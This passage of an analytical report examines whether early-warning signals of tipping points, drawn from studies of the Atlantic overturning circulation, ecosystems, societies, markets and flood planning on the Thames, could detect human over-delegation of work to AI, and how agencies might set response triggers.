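*Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (Shin, Oh and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the warning signs appear in models, but later than in the real ocean. In the eastern subpolar Atlantic, recovery from disturbances began to slow in the 1990s in observations and in the 2040s in a widely used model. The paper compares this with the amount of fresh water that the overturning circulation brings into the Atlantic. If the circulation brings fresh water in, a slowdown leaves the basin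 saltier, which helps the flow recover. If it carries fresh water out, a slowdown leaves the basin fresher, which weakens the flow further. In the 1990s the model's value was 0.22 Sv and the observed value was about 0.1 Sv, so the modelled circulation was better protected against further weakening. The model's value around 2050 is similar to the observed value around 2000.

This agreement between a statistical sign and a physical one is the best argument that the warning is real. It doesn't show when the AMOC would tip, and forecasts based on physics are also unsettled. In April 2026 ICCI's *AMOC May Weaken by Around 50% This Century with Even “Moderate” Emissions* (2026) summarised a study that used observations to correct the models and projected a weakening of 42–58% by 2100, compared with about 32% in the usual model average. Two months later Voosen's article for the journal *Science*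 reported new data suggesting that the AMOC may withstand warming better than feared. The AMOC may also have no fixed tipping temperature. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Just Found a Hidden Factor* (2026) describes research from Utrecht University in which the speed of warming helps determine whether the circulation survives.

### A simulated collapse that the usual signals missed

Nobody has instrumental records of an AMOC collapse, so researchers test warning signals on simulated ones. Christiansen and Yang (2026), in *On the robustness of Early Warning Indicators*, tested such signals in simulations of the AMOC, sea ice and the subpolar gyre, a ring of currents south of Greenland. The results generally depended on choices such as how much to smooth the data and what to count as normal variation. In some cases, the indicators changed significantly only after the system had tipped.

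Herrera-Marín (2026), in *Memory operator ensembles indicate proximity to criticality in simulated AMOC transitions*, studied one simulation in detail. The simulation increased the flow of fresh water into the North Atlantic slowly for 2,200 years, then reduced it at the same pace. The AMOC collapsed in year 1758, when the inflow was about 0.53 Sv, and recovered only after the inflow had dropped to about 0.08 Sv, a clear case of hysteresis.

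Autocorrelation and variance should have risen before the collapse, but both fell. Herrera-Marín compared them with the freshwater indicator and a new diagnostic, using only the data available up to each point in time.

| Indicator | Warning before collapse | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Autocorrelation | None | Fell below zero in the last decades |
| Variance | None | Crossed its trigger level only briefly |
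| Freshwater indicator | 29 years | 45 earlier alarms withdrawn |
| New diagnostic | 77 years | Alarm rule chosen after seeing the results |

In hindsight, it is easy to see that the freshwater indicator reaches its lowest point shortly before the collapse. Someone monitoring it in real time would have announced the lowest point 45 times, retracting the announcement each time the indicator fell further. Not all of these would count as ordinary false alarms, but a government that had acted on the first few would have had little trust in the last one.

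The new diagnostic fits 24 versions of a simple model to the flow at different depths, including the delayed effects of earlier years. Each version estimates how much of a slow disturbance remains after a year. The diagnostic gives a warning when the share of versions in which disturbances have almost stopped fading, averaged over the past 50 years, reaches 46%.

Herrera-Marín chose the alarm rule after looking at the results, so he fixed and published it before opening the second half of the simulation, in which the AMOC recovers. The rule failed this blind test. It produced four alarms, which were active 45% of the time, but none was active at the official date of the transition. One had lasted about 600 years and expired 12 years before that date. Herrera-Marín argues that this alarm correctly showed that the system had been close to its threshold for centuries. That may be true, but an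 alarm that lasts six centuries is of little use for deciding when to act.

In further simulations, a version of the rule warned of all four collapses caused by faster climate change, 8 to 35 years ahead. It raised no false alarms in three runs that didn't collapse, but with so few runs, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 71%. It gave no warning of three collapses caused by chance fluctuations, though one of these came too soon to test. A simpler method warned about 80 years ahead in two of the four climate change runs but missed the collapses in the other two.

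The 77-year warning also disappeared when the diagnostic used only the AMOC's total strength, because the signal was in how the flow varied with depth. *Projection, Memory, and the Validity of Scalar Early-Warning Signals* (2026) examined the same collapse and found no universal warning sign. The most consistent sign was variance in the freshwater indicator, which rose in all five periods tested, while the indicator's autocorrelation rose in three.

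Lohmann points out that water sinks in more than one part of the northern Atlantic, and one region could shut down before the others. In Lohmann's model, the predicted collapse depends heavily on which quantity is monitored, and rising signals often don't show whether a partial or full collapse is coming.

### The Amazon and coral reefs

In 2022 Chris Boulton, Timothy Lenton and Boers used satellite measurements of the water held in vegetation across the Amazon to estimate how quickly the forest recovers from disturbances. They found that more than three quarters of it had lost resilience since the early 2000s, particularly in drier areas and near human activity. The decline would have been hard to see from the amount of vegetation alone.

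The evidence about the forest has some of the same weaknesses as the evidence about the AMOC. Ben-Yami and colleagues point out that nobody is sure which satellite measure best represents the forest's stability, and that changes of satellite sensor can distort autocorrelation. Drought and deforestation both weaken the forest, so a model with a single, steadily rising pressure describes it poorly.

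Scientists could see that warm-water corals were in trouble without subtle statistics, because heat makes corals expel the algae that feed them and the reefs turn white. According to the Global Coral Reef Monitoring Network, bleaching in 1998 killed about 8% of the world's coral, and the world lost about 14% of its coral between 2009 and 2018. A global bleaching event that began in 2023 exposed more than 80% of reef area to damaging heat. Reef managers now use satellite temperature alerts to identify where bleaching is likely within weeks.

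In October 2025 the *Global Tipping Points Report* concluded that warm-water reefs were already passing their tipping point, which it put at about 1.2°C of global warming. Some reef scientists disagree and expect some corals to adapt. Both sides accept that the losses have occurred, so they agree on much more than AMOC researchers do. But much of the coral had already died by the time the evidence was this clear.

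### What governments and funders did

Monitoring of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) began in response to physical evidence. Voosen recounts that there were traces of past shutdowns and that climate models projected a weakening, but ship surveys were too sparse to check whether it was happening. British and American agencies then funded the RAPID array, 17 years before Boers published the statistical warning.

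The statistics may have contributed more to recent decisions. In 2024 more than 40 researchers wrote to the Nordic Council of Ministers that the risk of a collapse had been greatly underestimated. They cited the cold patch and a series of new studies. By then the new studies included both statistical warnings and physical modelling, whose influences are hard to separate. In 2025 Iceland classed a possible AMOC shutdown as a national security threat, which brought it into the government's emergency planning.

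Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £81 million to a programme on forecasting tipping points, focused on the Greenland ice sheet and the subpolar gyre. The agency funded the programme because of the uncertainty about tipping points, and the aim is to build the early-warning system that scientists don't yet have.

None of these decisions depended on knowing when the AMOC would collapse. AMOC researchers have 150 years of sea temperatures, two decades of direct measurements, well-understood physics and simulators in which they can make the circulation collapse, but they still can't tell whether the threshold is decades or centuries away. People watching for a loss of human influence have far shorter records and no tested simulator, so they should not expect to forecast when it would become irreversible. They might be able to show that an institution is becoming less able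 to recover, and they would need responses that are justified on that evidence alone.

The responses to the AMOC warnings have also been fairly cheap, mostly research and planning. Governments have gone further where they could see the damage. From 2004 Brazil used satellite alerts of newly cleared land to send inspectors into the Amazon, and yearly deforestation fell by about 80% by 2012. Lower crop prices and a boycott of soy from cleared land also helped. In 2018, after two consecutive years of mass bleaching, Australia announced more than A$500 million for the Great Barrier Reef. The largest share went to improving water quality, which does little to protect corals from heat.

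## Whether slowing recovery could warn of over-delegation to AI

Suppose the staff of a tax office hand extra cases to AI during a busy month. One year they take the cases back within a week, and the next year they need two months. The office may be approaching a point where staff stop taking the cases back. Researchers have looked for this kind of slowing in several human systems, though none involves delegation to AI.

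### Past societies

The longest records come from archaeology. Farming populations in Europe between about 8,000 and 4,000 years ago grew quickly and then collapsed. Sean Downey, Randall Haas and Stephen Shennan estimated the size of these populations from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains, since more people leave more remains. *Statistical study offers evidence of warning signs before Neolithic community collapse* (2016) reports that autocorrelation and variance both rose before the collapse in seven of nine regions. Simulations suggested that sampling biases and dating errors were unlikely to explain the pattern. But this hit rate doesn't tell us how often the same signs appeared in populations that kept growing.

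*Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2021) used finer data from what is now the southwestern United States. Tree rings in old building timber can show the exact year a tree was felled, so the researchers could count felled trees year by year over eight centuries. Construction boomed and collapsed several times, usually along with changes in architecture, pottery and settlement. The researchers reasoned that when people are losing confidence in the existing order, unrest after a bad harvest takes longer to fade.

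Autocorrelation in tree felling rose for decades before all but one of five transformations. The estimated probability of such a set of rises occurring by chance was 0.4%. Poor harvests alone don't explain the transformations, because some worse harvests had caused none. The exception was the most dramatic transformation, when the entire remaining farming population left in the late 1200s during a severe climatic downturn. No slowing of recovery preceded it.

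Scheffer and colleagues chose the collapse dates by eye, knowing how each period had ended. They also calculated autocorrelation over a moving window, usually of 60 years, so someone living at the time would have needed that many years of records to calculate the first value.

### Markets and public opinion

Stock markets allow a fairer test because they have daily data. Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016), in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down*, examined three American and two European share indices before major crashes, including those of 1987, 2000 and 2008. They found no evidence of slowing, since autocorrelation rose only weakly or not at all, although variance rose strongly.

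They also searched 115 years of the Dow Jones index for strong rises in variance and found 16. Nine came before a crash or a smaller economic crisis, and seven were false alarms. Even the successful signals were a poor guide to timing. The one for the crash of March 2000 began in December 1995, and the Dow roughly doubled before the crash.

Guttal and colleagues suggest that the markets crashed because disturbances were growing, while the markets' ability to recover stayed about the same. The same could happen in a workplace if each new AI model prompts a bigger wave of delegation than the last. One wave might make the delegation permanent even though staff had recovered from every earlier wave as quickly as ever.

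*Critical dynamics in population vaccinating behavior* (Pananos, Bury and colleagues, 2017) found more encouraging results for attitudes to vaccination, using tweets and Google searches about measles from the years around the 2014–15 Disneyland outbreak in California. As vaccination rates fell before the outbreak, swings in the number of pro-vaccine tweets from California became larger and lasted longer. After the outbreak, the swings became smaller and shorter, which the researchers call "critical speeding up", and vaccination rates recovered.

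The national results were less consistent, with autocorrelation in pro-vaccine tweets rising in only one of two datasets. In California, it rose when the researchers counted tweets by day but not when they counted by week, probably because most news holds attention online for less than a day. In their mathematical model, only about two thirds of the simulations showed the expected rise and fall.

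California never passed the tipping point, so a strict scorer would count the signal as a false alarm. But the danger may have been real, and people may have escaped it by reacting to the outbreak.

The closest parallel to AI delegation is a new technology displacing an old one. In *Early opportunity signals of a tipping point*, Boulton, Buxton and Lenton (2025) measured the daily share of advert views that went to electric cars on Auto Trader, a British car sales website. Five events between February 2020 and June 2022, including plans to ban new petrol cars and sudden rises in fuel prices, made this share jump. After each event, they timed how long the share took to fall three quarters of the way back. It took more than six times as long after the fifth event as after the second, which suggests that petrol cars were losing their hold on buyers' attention. Autocorrelation and variance also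 rose.

Five events are too few for a significance test, and they were of different kinds. A government announcement may be news for only a few days, whereas a high fuel price reminds drivers of electric cars every time they fill up. Attention may have taken longer to fall back after the later events simply because those disturbances lasted longer. Boulton and colleagues argue that measuring each return relative to its own spike controls for such differences, but this corrects for the size of the spike, not for how long its cause lasted.

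### What the delegation models predict

The two models of delegation described earlier can show whether recovery should slow in theory. Nobody has measured how quickly people adjust their delegation, so the models' results below can't be converted into weeks or years.

As before, s is a person's skill, a is the AI's skill and p is the share of tasks delegated. Suppose workers are fully skilled and delegate almost nothing, so s is 1 and p is close to 0. Then a busy week makes them delegate a little more. In the model by Park and colleagues, delegation changes as follows:

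dp/dt = p(1 − p)[γ(a − s) + δ·p̄]

Because p is small, 1 − p is almost 1. The peer-pressure term, δ·p̄, gets multiplied by p, and the product of two small numbers is small enough to ignore. With s = 1, that leaves:

dp/dt ≈ −γ(1 − a)p

The extra delegation therefore fades at the rate γ(1 − a). The equation used by Huang and Vishnoi is dp/dt = k·p(1 − p)[(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²], and the same steps give:

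dp/dt ≈ −k(1 − a)²p

Both rates fall to zero as a approaches 1, because workers have less reason to take the work back. In the table, γ and k are both 1. The halving time is how long the extra delegation takes to fall by half, as a multiple of the time it takes when a is 0.5. The last column gives the average human capability in Park and colleagues' simulations.

| AI skill a | γ(1 − a) | Halving time | k(1 − a)² | Halving time | Simulated human capability |
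|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | above 0.80 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.7 | 0.09 | 2.8 | above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.15 | 3.3 | 0.0225 | 11 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 5 | 0.01 | 25 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.0025 | 100 | under 0.05 |

Both models predict slowing, but it appears more clearly in delegation than in skill. Park and colleagues suggest monitoring measures of skill, but in their equations a small loss of skill recovers at a rate that doesn't depend on how good the AI is, as long as people aren't delegating. Skill would show the slowing only indirectly, when lingering delegation held it down. In the other model, the last part of a lost skill always returns slowly, which an analyst could easily mistake for a warning. Someone who is 0.1 below full skill and delegates nothing needs about 11 time units to halve the gap, and about 21 more to halve it again.

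The signal also reverses once an office delegates nearly everything. In the first model, if staff temporarily take back a few cases, those cases return to the AI at the rate γa + δ. This rate rises as AI improves, so fluctuations become shorter. An analyst who saw only the fluctuations might think the office was becoming more resilient, when its dependence on AI was becoming harder to disturb.

Apart from the constants γ and k, both recovery rates depend only on how far the AI falls short of a fully skilled person. Anyone who trusted the models could therefore test staff and AI on the same tasks instead of estimating recovery rates. Measuring recovery would add information only where people's behaviour departs from the models, for instance because managers set targets for AI use or staff keep to old habits.

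### Why the warning might fail

In the simulations by Park and colleagues, human capability collapses well before the recovery rate reaches zero. Between AI skill levels of 0.85 and 0.90, the halving time increases by only 50%, but chance fluctuations tip enough people into dependence to cut average capability by almost three quarters. A manager watching the recovery rate would have seen only a moderate slowdown.

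AI may also improve too quickly for this method, which requires conditions to change much more slowly than the system recovers. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (November 2026), METR reported that the length of software task AI can complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, it grows about tenfold in a year. Nobody knows how to convert task length into the parameter *a* in these models, but an office could plausibly go from safe to dependent between two annual reports.

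Even daily data might accumulate too slowly to give a reliable warning. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, 200 observations were too few to reveal an approaching tipping point reliably. An office making one observation each working day would need almost ten months to collect that many, and the task length would grow about sixfold in that time. Boulton and colleagues warn that if pressure on a social system builds very fast, there could be no early signal.

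Researchers also have not agreed on what to measure. For the Pueblo region, Scheffer and colleagues used tree felling. In *Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation* (2016), Spielmann, Peeples and colleagues looked for signals before two transformations in the same part of the country. Global Tipping Points' *Early warning signals* (2023) cites their work as finding that variance in settlement size was a reliable indicator. An analyst of AI delegation could measure the share of cases that AI decides, the share of its suggestions that staff accept, or the hours staff spend on each case, and these might move in different directions.

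Surveys and interviews are usually too infrequent to show when a society changed, according to Global Tipping Points' *Early warning signals in social-ecological systems* (2023). Software logs would track AI delegation often enough, but they could give false warnings. Autocorrelation in tweets can rise just because a holiday is coming, and a tax deadline might have the same effect on an office's logs. It is somewhat encouraging that in several models that combine people with an ecosystem, only the data on people gave a reliable warning of a tipping point.

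Publishing a signal can change what happens next. Traders act on their predictions of the market, which makes it harder to predict. Some people may also use a signal to hasten the change it was meant to prevent. Boulton and colleagues speak of "opportunity signals" because governments, firms and investors could use them to decide when to push a market past its tipping point. That is welcome if the aim is to replace petrol cars. But if a published signal showed that an occupation was close to depending on AI, a software company could use it to decide where a discount would win the most business.

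### Measuring recovery directly

Global Tipping Points' *Predicting tipping points* (2023) describes two ways to measure a social system's resilience. Researchers can time its return to normal after a known shock, or they can track autocorrelation over a long period. Timing the return looks more promising for over-delegation to AI, because a single shock gives an estimate within days.

AI outages provide such shocks. On 18 November 2025, for instance, a fault at the internet company Cloudflare disrupted ChatGPT and many other online services for several hours. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) says that natural experiments offer researchers more realism but less control. Researchers can't choose when an outage happens or how long it lasts. During a short one, many people will probably just wait or switch to another AI system, so it may show little about how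 well they can work without AI.

Studies of lost access have mostly measured how well people perform without AI, not how quickly they recover. Italy's ban on ChatGPT had no significant overall effect on programmers' output, but *Beyond Code* points out that the study covered only a short period after the ban. The customer-support agents mentioned earlier still worked faster during outages than before they got their AI assistant. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) is a diary study of knowledge workers who had to go without language models, but diaries are better for finding out what people struggle with than for timing how fast their output returns. Researchers don't yet appear to have timed repeated recoveries in the same workplace, which a test for slowing would require.

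A planned AI-free period would be more informative than an accidental outage. A benefits office with 12 teams could run the test like this:

1. Each team works without AI for one week every quarter, one team at a time. The team learns of it that Monday morning, and the office blocks all AI systems, including backups.
2. The team handles a random selection of ordinary cases. Outside assessors check a sample, so that fast but careless work doesn't count.
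3. Before the first drill, the office sets a target for correct decisions per hour, and it keeps that target in later years.
4. The recovery time is the number of working hours until the team reaches the target and stays there for half a day. A team that hasn't managed this by Friday evening gets the maximum, 40 hours.

Suppose teams take 10 hours on average to recover in the first quarter, and chance typically shifts a team's result by 4 hours from one quarter to the next. With these invented figures, the average for 12 teams varies by about 1.2 hours, and the difference between two quarterly averages by about 1.6 hours. The office could decide in advance that recovery has slowed if the average is at least 13.3 hours, a third above its first value, in two consecutive quarters.

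If nothing had changed, chance would push the average above 13.3 hours in about 2% of quarters, and less often twice in a row. If the true recovery time had grown to 15 hours, the average would exceed 13.3 in about 85% of quarters. The office would need about half a year to confirm the slowing. At the recent pace, the task length METR measures would more than triple in that time. An office with fewer teams would need longer, or would detect only larger changes.

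Drills also give staff practice, which can speed up the recovery they are meant to measure. In simulations by Park and colleagues with an AI skill of 0.9, making AI unavailable a quarter of the time raised average human capability from 0.13 to 0.35. That is a good reason to hold drills, but frequently drilled teams may recover faster than the rest of the organisation could. To check for this, the office could drill a few extra teams only once a year and compare their recovery with that of the frequently drilled teams.

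Slower recovery in these drills wouldn't prove that a tipping point was near. The drills measure how fast staff get back up to speed once the AI is gone, but the models predict that staff will take longer to reclaim work after a burst of delegation. The office could measure that delay from its logs by counting the days after each busy period until the share of cases handled by AI had fallen three quarters of the way back to its earlier level. If staff do well in drills but take longer each year to reclaim their cases, they still have the skill and are choosing to use it less.

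### How far to trust the idea

Recovery plausibly slows as people come close to delegating too much. The two delegation models predict this, and in the vaccination model used by Pananos and colleagues, refusal similarly fades more slowly as the perceived risk of the vaccine approaches the strength of social norms. But all three models assume that people can settle into more than one stable pattern, and nobody has demonstrated this for AI delegation. Huang and Vishnoi propose testing it by giving people randomly chosen tasks to do without AI, tracking their skill and delegation over time, and estimating where the boundary between the two patterns lies. If the model is right, people who start on opposite sides of that boundary should diverge.

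Slowing recovery would be very hard to detect in government statistics, which are too infrequent and too far removed from individual workplaces. Even the honeybee study required more data than a beekeeper could collect in time, and the mites it dealt with weren't improving every few months as AI is. Drills and logs have a better chance of detecting slowing in large organisations that can repeat the measurement several times a year.

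How well slowing recovery predicts over-delegation to AI is unknown. Of the human systems discussed here, only the stock market has a century-long count of false alarms, and there the useful signal was variance rather than slowing. To find out, researchers would need recovery times from many workplaces, including some that delegate heavily but can still take the work back. Until then, an office whose recovery times are growing has good reason to practise more and to look for the cause, but it can't infer how long it has before it can no longer take the work back.

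## Setting the level that triggers a response

An office whose recovery times are growing still has to decide how long they may get before somebody must step in. People usually start by choosing a limit they don't want to cross, ideally with some margin before the suspected threshold. They then set the trigger far enough ahead of that limit to leave time for the response. Finally, they adjust the trigger level for the harm that a false alarm and a miss would each do.

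### Working back from the limit

Suppose an agency wants its staff to be able to handle at least 40% of the usual cases without AI, and the share they handle in a yearly drill is falling by 2 percentage points a year. It takes one year to collect and publish the figures, two for ministers to decide on a response, three to hire and train people, and one more before the new staff raise the share. Over those seven years it will fall by 14 points, so the trigger level has to be 54%.

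This level applies to the published score. By the time the agency reads 54, the true score is already 52, and it will fall another 12 points before the response takes effect.

The calculation assumes a steady decline. If the decline speeds up to 3 points a year as soon as the score reaches 54, the score crosses the limit in less than five years and is down to 33 when help arrives. If the yearly fall starts at 2 points and grows by half a point each year, the score is down to 29.5 when help arrives. A cautious agency would use the fastest decline it considers plausible. The trigger level would be 61 for a decline of 3 points a year and 68 for 4 points.

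A faster response allows a lower trigger level. If ministers approve and fund the response in advance, the agency no longer has to allow two years for a decision, so the trigger level can drop from 54 to 50. The agency can then wait two years longer for better evidence.

Drill scores also vary by chance. If they typically vary by 4 points, an office with a steady true score of 58 will score 54 or less about one year in six. Requiring two low scores in a row cuts this to about one pair of years in 40, but it delays the response by a year, so the trigger level has to rise by 2 points to compensate.

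### Weighing false alarms against misses

Suppose a harmful event has a base rate of 5% a year, and an indicator has a hit rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 15%. Over 1,000 years, there would be 50 events, 35 of them with a warning, and about 143 false alarms. An event would therefore follow only 35 of 178 alarms, or about 20%.

If four out of five alarms are false, responding to an alarm is worthwhile when the response costs less than 20% of the loss it would avert if the alarm were correct. It is worth spending up to £20 million on a response that would avert a £100 million loss, or up to £10 million if the response would prevent only half that loss.

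The same reasoning helps to choose between trigger levels. The table shows the average total cost of responses and unprevented losses over a century, where one response costs 1 unit. The figures are invented, and each response is assumed to protect for one year and prevent the whole loss.

| Loss from one event | Never respond | Strict trigger (50% hits, 5% false alarms) | Middle trigger (70%, 15%) | Sensitive trigger (90%, 40%) | Respond every year |
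|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | **20** | 25 | 45 | 100 |
| 20 | 100 | 57 | **48** | 53 | 100 |
| 50 | 250 | 132 | 93 | **68** | 100 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 507 | 318 | 143 | **100** |

The larger the loss, the more sensitive the best trigger level is. A sensitive trigger can still be the right choice even if nine out of ten of its alarms are false. However, people may stop believing the alarms, and the table doesn't account for this.

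### Losses that nobody can undo

An irreversible loss is larger because it never ends. Suppose losing a function costs £10 million a year and people discount future costs at 3% a year. If they can restore the function after five years, the present value of the loss is about £46 million. If they can never restore it, the present value is about £333 million. If the chance of losing the function is 20%, a response is worth at most £9 million in the first case and £67 million in the second.

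Small yearly chances also add up. An event with a 5% chance of happening each year has about a 40% chance of happening within ten years, and if it is permanent, there will be no later chance to respond better.

But responses can be irreversible too. An agency that scraps a working AI system after a false alarm may never recover the money, when waiting a year might have shown that the alarm was false. It makes sense to start with reversible steps, such as pausing further automation, and to require stronger evidence for irreversible ones. Treating a permanent loss as infinitely bad would justify every response to any alarm, however harmful the response, so the calculation could no longer rank them.

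A more serious objection is that nobody knows the base rate or the size of the loss for an event that has never happened. One reply is to calculate how high the base rate must be to justify acting on an alarm. If a response costs 10% of the loss it would avert, and the hit and false alarm rates are as above, the base rate must be above 2.3%. People who put it at 3% and at 30% can then agree to act on an alarm without agreeing on the base rate.

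This answers the objection only partly, because someone who puts the base rate at 0.5% will still disagree, and the hit and false alarm rates for gradual disempowerment are also unknown. Researchers could estimate these rates only for smaller events, such as failed attempts to take work back from AI. The objection applies less to the lead-time calculation, which needs a limit, a rate of decline and a response time, but no probability that the event will occur.

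### How London plans for a rising sea

Planners in London have relied mainly on lead times because they can't predict how fast the sea will rise. The Thames Barrier (a row of movable gates across the river) and a network of walls and embankments protect 1.42 million people from tidal floods. The Thames Estuary 2100 Plan, published in 2012, assumed a sea-level rise of 90 centimetres by 2100 but can be adapted to a rise of as much as 2.7 metres.

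The plan uses *adaptive pathways*. Planners map out several possible sequences of measures, commit only to the next steps, and monitor conditions to decide when to take further steps or switch to another sequence. Ramsbottom and Reeder (2008), in *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future*, described how to time each decision:

1. Find the value of an indicator, such as sea level, at which the present defences stop being good enough.
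2. Estimate from its rate of change when it will reach that value.
3. Count back the years needed to plan and build the next defence.
4. Move the decision earlier still, to allow for uncertainty in the forecast.

In their example, if water levels rise faster, the decision to raise the defences downriver of the barrier moves from 2030 to 2015. The decision to build a barrage, a much larger structure, moves from 2120 to 2090.

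One of the plan's limits is on how often the barrier closes. Frequent closures leave less time for maintenance and make the barrier less reliable. Ramsbottom and Reeder used a limit of 70 closures a year, but the Environment Agency, which runs the barrier, now uses an average of 50.

In *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), the Environment Agency describes the ten indicators it tracks, including sea level, extreme water levels, river flows, the condition of the defences, barrier closures, the number of people at risk, and public attitudes. It uses them for different decisions instead of merging them into a single score. Water levels and river flows determine how high the defences must be, while habitat data determine how much new marsh the agency has to create.

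The Environment Agency reviews the indicators every five years and the whole plan every ten. At the first review, in 2016, it found the estuary changing roughly as expected and kept the dates unchanged. However, it had no data on waves and couldn't accurately measure the habitat between high and low tide. The next full review changed several dates, according to the agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*.

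| | 2012 plan | 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Finish raising defences upriver of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose how to upgrade or replace the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the upgraded or new barrier working | 2070 | 2070 |
| Finish raising defences downriver | 2040 | 2040 |
| Time allowed for planning the downriver work | 5 years | 10–15 years |

The planners had allowed between a third and half of the time they now consider necessary, which suggests that response times estimated at a desk can be much too short. In the drill example, an error of five to ten years would raise the trigger level by 10 to 20 points.

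Brand and Haigh's *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool* describes simulations of how often the barrier will have to close as the sea rises, allowing for tidal cycles, storms and forecasting errors. These simulations contributed to the decision to bring the upriver deadline forward by 15 years. The actual number of closures varied so much, from a handful in most years to 50 in 2013–14, that it had shown no statistically significant increase by 2021, and a trigger based on such an increase would not have been met. Ramsbottom and Reeder had warned that monitoring might reveal a change too late, and recommended staying in close contact with the people who predict such changes.

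Even the new dates may be too late. In August 2026 The Greenwich Wire (2026), a local news site, relayed a *Financial Times* report that officials had told ministers the barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060. A replacement could take up to 30 years to build and cost at least £20 billion. If it took 30 years, work would have to start by 2030 to finish in 2060, or by 2020 to finish in 2050. *Climate Change Adaptation and Risk Management Case Studies* (2024), from the German development agency GIZ, puts the lead time for a major change at 20 to 30 years. Even with a 20-year lead time, a decision in 2040 would be in time only for a barrier needed in 2060.

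The Thames plan is good evidence that an agency can keep monitoring for more than a decade and move deadlines before a disaster forces it to. It is weaker evidence that governments will pay when payment is due, because the most expensive decision has not yet been made. Sea level near the mouth of the Thames has recently risen by about 3.6 millimetres a year. AI changes far more in a few months than the sea does in five years, so an agency that copied the plan for AI would need much more frequent reviews.

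### Combining indicators

A single indicator is simple to use, but it can fail for reasons unrelated to the danger. Suppose an agency has three indicators with independent errors, each with a hit rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 15%, and the base rate of the danger is 5%. The rule for how many indicators must signal before the agency responds then makes a large difference.

| Sound the alarm when | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Chance that an alarm is right |
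|---|---|---|---|
| One chosen indicator reaches its trigger level | 70% | 15% | 20% |
| Any of the three does | 97% | 39% | 12% |
| At least two do | 78% | 6% | 40% |
| All three do | 34% | 0.3% | 84% |

A two-out-of-three rule is better than a single indicator on every measure if the indicators err independently, but real indicators rarely do. If a new tax law slows every office, drill scores, restoration times and error-catching rates might all worsen, and three indicators would provide little more information than one. An agency should therefore look for indicators with different weaknesses, such as a drill, an outside audit of decisions and a count of trainees.

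Requiring two indicators to reach their trigger levels also delays the response until the second one does. If trainee numbers fall ten years before drill scores do, waiting for both loses most of the warning time. The agency could start planning when the first indicator reaches its trigger level and start spending when the second does.

Averaging indicators into an index has a different weakness, because good results can hide a bad one. An office that catches nearly all of the AI's errors could have a healthy average even if it needs 40 days to restore manual work and its clients can wait only 14. Where each condition is essential, failing any one should trigger a response.

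### Level and speed

A trigger level of 54 is right only for a decline of 2 points a year. An agency can allow for how fast the score is falling by dividing the distance to the limit by the yearly fall, much as the Thames planners do. A score of 70 falling by 5 points a year will reach the limit of 40 in six years. A response that takes seven years would already be late, but the score would not reach 54 for another three years. A score of 50 falling by half a point a year will take 20 years to reach 40, so the agency can wait.

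The speed of a decline is harder to measure than the level. If chance shifts each drill score by 4 points, it shifts the difference between two consecutive scores by about 5.7, enough to obscure a decline of 2 points. Comparing scores five years apart reduces the error to about 1.1 points a year, but is slower to detect a recent acceleration.

A rule based on speed alone can miss a slow loss completely, as can a comparison with a rolling average. The safest rule is to respond when either the level or the estimated time left reaches its trigger, even though this causes some extra false alarms.

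### Binding rules and discretion

Reaching the trigger level can either oblige someone to act or leave them free to decide. A binding rule is faster and harder for interested parties to delay, but it forces a response even when the indicator is wrong. A government bound by the Sahm rule would have sent out recession relief in the summer of 2024, when the rule's inventor doubted the signal. Bank regulators face the same choice when they set capital buffers, as do AI companies with capability thresholds.

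Letting officials decide whether to respond to an alarm is riskier than usual with gradual disempowerment, because they may be saving money through AI or relying on AI for advice about the alarm. A reasonable compromise is to make the response the default. Cheap, reversible steps would start automatically, and the rest would follow unless an independent body published its reasons for stopping them within, say, 60 days.

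The Thames plan relies heavily on cooperation. The Environment Agency maintains only 12% of the estuary's 3,000 or so fixed defences. Under an 1879 law it can have defences in London repaired and charge their owners, but elsewhere it has no express power to make owners maintain theirs. The plan's advisers wrote to the environment secretary asking for legal force in spatial planning and a long-term source of funding, according to UK Climate Risk's *TE2100 Advisory Group*. The Environment Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* puts the plan's cost from 2023 to 2100 at £16.2 billion, about 50% more than estimated in 2012, partly because defences are deteriorating faster than expected.

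### When to act without waiting for a trigger

A permanent safeguard is better than a trigger if it is worth its cost even in years without an alarm. With the middle trigger in the earlier table, an event still follows 1.8% of those years, so any safeguard whose yearly cost is less than 1.8% of the loss it would avert is worth keeping permanently. With the sensitive trigger, the limit is 0.9%. Keeping case files that people can read, or a right of appeal to an official who can overrule the AI, might well cost that little.

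Permanent safeguards are also better when the response would take longer than the time any warning could provide. If an agency needs ten years instead of three to train an experienced auditor, the whole response takes 14 years and the trigger level rises from 54 to 68. An agency that starts with a score of 65 would already be below its trigger level on the first day. It would do better to keep training a few auditors every year.

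Some safeguards keep a later, more expensive response possible. According to *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, the Environment Agency wants to secure rights to land for every barrier option until it chooses one, because land along the estuary is in such demand. A ministry could similarly insist on owning its data and on contracts that let it leave an AI supplier, long before it has any reason to leave.

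Safeguards that are cheap individually can be expensive together. If each one costs 1% of the loss it is meant to prevent, 50 of them cost half as much as the loss. Safeguards can also become less effective without anyone noticing, so the agency has to keep testing them.

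## How financial early-warning systems have performed

Bank regulators have used both triggers and permanent safeguards, and have had many crises to learn from. Economists began building warning systems for currency and banking crises in the 1990s. European regulators later used one of the signals to help decide how much capital banks must hold.

### Predicting currency crises

In 1998 Graciela Kaminsky, Saul Lizondo and Carmen Reinhart published an influential method for predicting currency crises, in which a country's currency suddenly loses value or its central bank rapidly spends its foreign reserves to prevent that. They counted a month as a crisis when a weighted average of the currency's fall and the loss of reserves was more than three standard deviations above its mean.

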